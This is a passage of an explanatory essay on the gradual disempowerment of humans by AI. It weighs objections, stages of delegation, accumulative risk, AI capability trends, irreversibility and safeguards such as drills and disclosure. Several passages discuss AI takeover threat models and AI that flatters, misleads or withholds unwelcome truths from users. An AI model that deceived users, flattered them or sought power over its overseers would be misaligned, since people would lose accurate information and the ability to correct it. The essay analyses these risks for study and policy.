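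One objection is that ordinary people never had much control. In a 2014 analysis of 1,779 US policy questions, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that the preferences of average citizens had almost no independent effect on what the government did. Kulveit and colleagues wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, and some of them largely agree. In the online discussion of the paper, one calls today's world highly dysfunctional, and another argues that even chief executives and prime ministers often serve their institutions more than they direct them.

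In one respect, this makes the threat look worse. Gilens and Page found that average citizens often got what they wanted anyway, because richer citizens wanted it too. If people do fairly well without much explicit control, something else must be protecting them. It may well be that others need their work, a need AI could remove without changing elections.

But people with little control also have less to lose, and some AI-run offices might treat them better than the offices they replaced. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who objects to every handover, but it is less reassuring about irreversible ones, since people might discover only later that the AI was not well aligned.

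### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including those of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh, for leaving out the social mechanisms that could stop them. He argues that these scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback, so society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In the past, people have interpreted new technologies, argued about them and organised. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI.

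Jedlička adds reactance, a psychological mechanism in which people try to regain a freedom they feel someone is taking away. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger protections for workers, for example, while China's ruling party keeps tighter control over companies and public debate. A loss of control might therefore happen in some places and not others.

Even the expectation of powerful AI could provoke a movement strong enough to change how companies develop it. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity", and it could happen before the technology people fear arrives.

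In the coupling calculation, a backlash would make *c* negative, because losing control would make people more attentive. If *b* is 0.5 and *c* is −0.5, a shock of 1 shrinks to 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8.

The main reply is that resistance often works because institutions need the people who resist. The screenwriters won limits on the use of AI partly because studios needed them to write scripts. If AI could write scripts that viewers liked just as much, a strike would cost the studios far less. Resistance is therefore likely to work best early, possibly before the clearest evidence of harm appears.

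The British government used soldiers to suppress the machine-breakers even though it needed workers, and a government with automated security forces would not have to worry about soldiers changing sides. Jedlička accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment, and that a failed revolt may strengthen the order it attacks. He also warns that our record of escaping such traps may reflect survivorship bias. His criticism makes a smooth, worldwide decline seem less likely, but it doesn't show that people would win the conflicts he expects.

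### Whether AI would warn people in time

In the discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, one critic argues that if developers succeed in building AI that tries to do what its users want, people would ask it what was likely to happen, learn that they were about to lose control, and ask how to prevent it. They might not need to cooperate with each other, since each shareholder or politician has selfish reasons to keep power.

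*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argues that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies could all consult truthful AI and are few enough to make a deal. A gradual process would also give everyone time to understand it, and millions of AI researchers could meanwhile work on making AI more trustworthy.

This objection is strong, and one of the paper's co-authors admits that they didn't directly address it. The discussion produced several replies:

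- A warning does not remove competition. The two insurers in the earlier example could know exactly what would happen if both dropped review, and each would still gain by dropping it. If cooperation is expensive, the co-author says, people might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open".
- The AI may serve an institution and not the person asking. A ministry's AI system could recognise that the government needs radical reform and still refuse to help an official bring it about.
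- People may not want the advice. One commenter proposes a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", by which an AI that satisfies people's preferences can't supply wisdom they lack. If they prefer comfort now to safety later, it may give them comfort.

The last reply is believable because users of existing chatbots already rate some conversations that flatter or mislead them more favorably than average. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* develops this into a scenario in which companies stop selling AI that tells unwelcome truths, and people treat its warnings as political attacks. The essay calls the scenario more convincing than expected but still doubtful, because companies need AI to be truthful wherever customers can check it, and that truthfulness may carry over to other subjects.

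It may also not be enough for only some of the relevant decision-makers to listen to their AI assistants. The same commenter imagines that half of them let their assistants negotiate a treaty to keep humans in charge, while the other half think this is stupid. The race to remove oversight would then continue.

The objection is strongest against the claim that everybody loses control. A president who asks for and gets an honest warning has the motive and means to protect the presidency, but a clerk who gets the same warning may want to act on it and lack the means. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that if developers solve alignment, disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

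More basically, the premise that people fail to recover control is hard to satisfy because permanent disempowerment, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines it, requires that people have no realistic means of restoring their influence. One workable means would make the premise false.

### Whether the result would be a catastrophe

People could lose control and still live well. They might even be happier if benevolent AI ran society for them, much as passengers are glad that somebody else flies the plane. Christiano argued in his exchange with Critch that looking after people may cost so little that competition would hardly discourage it.

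Bales gives two reasons to expect worse. Many AI systems would serve the narrow interests of one company or country, and they might waste resources fighting each other. They might also pursue measurable targets, as in Christiano's story. Governments already do this, but they still depend on people who can object when a target no longer reflects how well they live. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the outcome could be as bad as human extinction, because people need a lot of land, energy and food, and other users might outbid them for these resources.

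Extinction requires much more than a loss of control. Those in charge would have to let people starve even though feeding them was cheap, and everyone who could prevent this would have to fail. Fewer things would have to go wrong for people to end up comfortable but powerless. Whether that would be a catastrophe depends partly on values, including how much it matters that people choose their own future even if someone else would choose better.

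### AI takeover and human power grabs

Gradual displacement can happen without anyone wanting power, since each company or office may only be trying to save money. This differs from an AI takeover, in which AI systems seek power and seize it from people, and from a human power grab, in which a small group uses AI to take power from everyone else.

The difference affects what safety researchers should look for. Chin and colleagues report that the AI company xAI treats loss of control as a major risk and measures tendencies such as deception and sycophancy in its models. These tests could reveal a system that might act against its users, but not that a county had replaced its caseworkers with an honest system.

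Displacement could still make a takeover easier. If AI already made most important decisions, it would need less ability to seize the rest and would take a smaller risk in doing so. Bales points out that even a system with a modest desire for power might then try to take over. People who couldn't agree on what was happening would also be slower to stop it. Bales admits that earlier crises might make people more wary of AI, but doubts that this would make up for their weaker ability to respond.

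It could help human plotters for some of the same reasons. A general who wants to overthrow a government needs thousands of soldiers to obey, and some may refuse. Automated forces could remove that obstacle. Confusion would help too, because the general could dismiss a genuine recording of the plot as a fake. And where power is already concentrated, one strike may be enough to capture it. Bales mentions a theory that this is why Spain found the centralised societies of South America easier to conquer than the more scattered ones of the north.

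The three threats can also occur together. Kulveit and colleagues use the British monarchy as an example of an institution that kept its formal power but lost its real power, but a commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that this hardly happened quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688 after challenging Parliament again. Later monarchs gave up much of their remaining power without a fight, partly because they knew what had happened to Charles and James.

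## How displacement could unfold over decades, and whether it could be reversed

British monarchs lost control of the government over more than two centuries, one kind of decision at a time. An organisation could lose control to AI in the same piecemeal way. Take a bank that lends to small businesses:

| Stage | What the loan officer does | Sign that the bank has reached it | What could halt the process there |
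|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Reads each application, sees an AI system's score and decides | Officers often decide against the score | The score turns out to be no better than the officers |
| Default | Can change the system's decision, which otherwise stands | Officers have to give reasons only when they disagree | The bank asks for reasons for agreeing too |
| Approval | Signs decisions in batches | Officers spend seconds on each case | A court rules that a signature is not a review |
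| Exception handling | Sees only the cases the system flags | Nobody opens most of the files | The bank also sends officers ordinary cases at random |
| Absence | No longer works there | No employee has ever judged a loan without AI | Customers move to a bank that still has loan officers |

An organisation can stop at any stage or skip some. American mortgage lenders have used automated underwriting since 1995, but people still handle unusual applications. A new online lender could start at the last stage, because it has no loan officers to dismiss.

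A later stage doesn't always mean less control. An officer who signs decisions on 1,000 applications in a day of just over eight hours has 30 seconds for each. If she sees only the 20 hardest, she has 25 minutes for each and can judge them properly. But she never sees the applications that the system wrongly classifies as easy.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

Many limited problems might together endanger humanity, even if each one, such as a bank losing control of its loans, would not do so alone. Kasirzadeh (2024) describes how this could happen in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Her accumulative hypothesis is that AI causes a series of smaller disruptions, which weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. She contrasts this with the more familiar decisive hypothesis, in which one abrupt event kills everyone or permanently cripples civilisation.

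In a decisive catastrophe, a single superintelligent system causes damage that spreads almost everywhere and meets no effective resistance. In an accumulative catastrophe, many ordinary AI systems each damage part of society. The damage spreads along particular connections, such as from lost jobs to politics, and each problem makes the others harder to fix. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI for the decisive risk, and a network of bodies that watch different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do, for the accumulative risk.

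Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Nobody trusts official information enough to cooperate, governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

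As a society becomes more fragile, it is more likely to collapse even if shocks get no worse. If it takes a once-in-1,000-years shock or larger to make a society collapse, the chance of that happening within 30 years is about 3%. If a once-in-a-century shock is enough, the chance rises to 26%.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, so a local crisis can quickly become global, as Covid did. But Covid is also evidence of resilience, since world output passed its 2019 level in 2021, and connections also spread vaccines and money. Kasirzadeh's diagram allows for temporary recoveries, which partly answers Jedlička's criticism, but she has no data on whether societies would recover more slowly than AI damaged them.

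Gradual disempowerment doesn't need a blackout or any other trigger, and it could happen in a society that seems to be thriving.

### Richer but less powerful

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of economic disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth or even grow richer, but their share of economic influence shrinks. They might live well on dividends or government payments while AI systems decide what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that is rich overall. They might be outbid for land and energy, and firms might stop maintaining the supply chains they rely on because people had become a small part of the market.

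Competition could produce relative displacement without making anyone poorer. For example, if firms that delegate their decisions to AI start with 10% of an economy's output and grow by 8% a year while the rest grow by 5%, they would reach half of all output after about 78 years. Their output starts at one-ninth of the others' and the ratio rises by a factor of 1.08/1.05 each year, so the two are equal after ln 9 / ln(1.08/1.05) years.

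| Growth of delegating firms | Their share after 20 years | Years to reach half | Years to reach half if 5% of the other firms' output also switches each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% a year | 16% | 78 | 10 |
| 15% a year | 41% | 24 | 8 |

The last column shows that imitation matters much more than growth. Once other firms start copying those that delegate, nearly doubling the growth rate shortens the timeline by only about two years. Forecasts of displacement therefore depend mainly on how readily organisations switch to delegating, and some will switch back.

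In the 24-year case, the firms that keep people in charge more than triple their output while their share of total output falls from 90% to 50%. Their staff and owners could be better off than ever and see no reason to complain.

Relative disempowerment can become absolute if necessities get scarce. Suppose a family has an income of 100 and spends 30 on food, heating and rent. If its income doubles but those prices rise tenfold, it needs 300 for the same necessities and has only 200, however cheap everything else has become.

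The computer scientist David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, says in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025 that there may be a long and comfortable period before the machine economy grows enough to make land or energy scarce. By then, people might have lost the political power to protect their share. He admits he has no conclusive argument that people would eventually lose even a small income from property, and a small share of a vast economy could be plenty.

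### How fast AI is improving

AI's abilities are growing much faster than the 8% a year in that example. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report the latest "time horizons" from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025 and are now up to 27 hours for public models. They are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. If this continued, by late 2028 models could do a task that takes a person a full working year.

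Most of these tasks involve software, and a computer can check the results. Models do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

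Some forecasters now expect AI to take over AI research very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. Less than three months earlier, even the member who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also put the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

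Their main new evidence is a study of one company, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lifland and colleagues' summary, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

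Results from everyday work are less dramatic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. These rates suggest a time horizon of a few hours rather than 27 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR measures how long tasks take generally skilled people, while a company's own experts may do the same task up to ten times faster. Still, agents doubled their success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months.

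### How fast organisations hand over authority

None of these figures measures who makes the decisions. OpenAI says people are still central to its research. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them.

Past handovers have taken from a few years to half a century. Passengers could have operated push-button lifts by about 1900, but many large buildings kept lift operators until the 1950s or later. Passengers felt safer with an operator, and owners had little to gain from hurrying. A strike by New York's operators in 1945 helped change owners' minds.

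Share trading changed much faster. In January 2005 the New York Stock Exchange, where people on the trading floor still processed many orders, handled about 79% of trading in the shares it listed. By October 2009 it handled 25%, and the average time to complete a small order had fallen from about ten seconds to less than one. New rules had stopped protecting slow, manual price quotes from faster electronic competitors. Traders could also see at once which exchange was quicker and send their next order there.

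Advanced AI would probably spread through different institutions at different speeds. An online retailer can test an AI system on thousands of customers in a day, but a court may need years to learn whether an AI system's bail decisions were good. So even if advanced AI arrived by 2028, it could take decades to displace people in courts and hospitals, as those who regard AI as a normal technology expect.

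But a rapid arrival would change the decades-long scenario. New firms could start without human decision-makers and quickly outgrow the old ones, which would increase competitive pressure. Regulators would have less time to learn from early mistakes. Yet people would find it easier to take back control early on, because more of them would remember how to do the work. If careers last 40 years and workers' ages are evenly spread, seven-eighths of the people who did a job are still of working age five years after it disappears, but only a quarter are after 30 years.

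A sudden loss of control could cut the slow scenario short. Christiano, whose 2019 essay describes a gradual loss of control, now sees a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes this but calls such near-term fears an outlier. The slow scenario could also end early if people came to trust a superintelligent AI and chose to give it control. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz reports that many people in the field oppose this but expect strong pressure towards it.

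### What makes a loss irreversible

A loss of control is irreversible in practice if stopping the AI would cause more damage than people could bear before they could take over its work, or if those who want to take over lack the power to. A hospital that can manage for a week without its AI system but needs five years to train replacement staff can't simply switch the system off. It could still regain control if it kept the system running while it trained them.

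Organisations have often had to return to human or manual work after a system failed. None of the cases below involved modern AI, and hackers caused two of the failures.

| Case | How people recovered | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power companies, 2015 | Workers drove to substations and reset switches by hand | Up to six hours | About 225,000 customers lost power |
| Norsk Hydro, an aluminium producer, 2019 | Staff ran production lines manually and used paper | Weeks | At least £45 million |
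| A-level exam grades in England, 2020 | The government replaced an algorithm's grades with teachers' | Four days | Far more top grades than in earlier years |
| Delta Air Lines, 2024 | Staff repaired computers and rebuilt crew schedules | Five days | About $500 million and 7,000 cancelled flights |

Lost skills are the most obvious obstacle to reversing displacement. At some Norsk Hydro plants, retired workers came back to help run them the old way. That would not have been possible 30 years after the plants automated. But people can relearn a skill if somebody else still has it. The US Naval Academy dropped navigation by the stars around the turn of the century and brought it back in 2015, because satellite navigation might fail. The Navy had help from the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching it. If every organisation automates the same work at once, nobody may be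 left to teach it. Withholding AI for a while might then be the only way to rebuild the skill, as with shared knowledge that has fallen below its tipping point.

Rebuilding a dismantled institution takes much longer. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads, in 1989. When it decided in 2000 to make more, it had few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. Production resumed in 2008, after a final effort that cost $69 million. Automation didn't cause this loss, but a government that closed its benefits offices could face a similar problem. The United States could wait eight years for Fogbank because it already had working warheads, but a family without benefits can't wait that long.

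Dependence makes waiting harder. The Ukrainian companies recovered in hours because they still had manual switches and workers who could use them. When a faulty software update crashed Delta's computers, the airline had people who knew how to schedule crews, but not enough of them to reassign thousands of crews by hand, so its only practical option was to repair the computers. AI researchers are already reluctant to give up their agents. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. This shows how much they value the agents, but not that they couldn't work without them.

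Weakened political leverage could stop people from using the skills and institutions they still have. In 2020 the algorithm set nearly 40% of A-level grades in England lower than teachers had, and pupils protested in the streets. The government gave way within days, partly because angry pupils and parents could vote and the teachers' grades were already on file. Duvenaud told Wiblin that governments tolerate protest partly because most people have to go to work. If 30% or 40% of people had no jobs and could protest all day with AI's help, he thinks governments would restrict their freedom. The exam case doesn't test this, because the government still needed those pupils as future workers and taxpayers. No state has yet been able to manage without its people, so there is no precedent for people winning back control from a state that can.

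### Which safeguards people have tried

Regulators have long required at least two pilots on large passenger aircraft. In 2025 the European Union's aviation regulator concluded that nobody could yet show that having one pilot alone at the controls during cruise was as safe as having two. Because the rule applies to every airline, no airline can gain an advantage by dropping a pilot. Moon and Boudreaux, whose coalition model measures how many people a decision needs, propose similar minimums for human participation in government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure, though these would not guarantee that the people present have effective control.

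Governments and companies have made partial attempts to track who makes decisions. In 2020 Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of the algorithms they use. The registers describe each system's purpose, but residents also need to know how often officials change the results. OpenAI now publishes figures on how its researchers work with agents and argues that the law should require AI companies to report such indicators. Anthropic's redactions show why a legal duty may be necessary. Moon and Boudreaux want organisations to track the human share of decision-making for years, because each change may look minor on its own. The bank could start by publishing how many loans it decides at each of the five stages.

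In 2025 Duvenaud told Wiblin about a project to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would track how much control people are losing, but the index is still mostly a plan. A simple average could hide the most dangerous losses. If people lost all control over 5% of decisions and kept the rest, the average would fall only from 100 to 95, even if that 5% included every decision about the police and the army.

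In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) doubts that procedures like these are enough. In a simulation, people's ability to govern falls below the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. Letting people contest AI decisions and reserving some attention for high-impact problems delays this to between 25 and 35 years, but doesn't prevent it. These dates come from a model and aren't evidence about real governments. The extra decade in the model would still be valuable if people used it to adopt stronger measures. Sahoo suggests protecting the budgets of institutions that work on long-term problems, and having people make some important decisions even when AI would be faster, so that they don't lose the skill.

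Drills in working without AI are the best-tested way to keep such skills. Pilots practise flying by hand, and hospitals rehearse for computer failures. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, which means keeping the expertise and records needed to do so. The lost output can be small. If the bank works without AI on one of its 22 working days each month, at half its usual speed, it loses about 2.3% of its output. For a firm growing by 8% a year, that is less than four months' growth. The loss does not compound, because a regular drill lowers output without slowing its growth.

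The bank has to start these drills before its last experienced loan officer leaves, and practising one day a month won't show whether it could cope with a month-long failure. Drills can also cover a whole industry. British banks and regulators jointly rehearse a major disruption every two years, though they practise keeping payments and markets running, not judging borrowers without a score.
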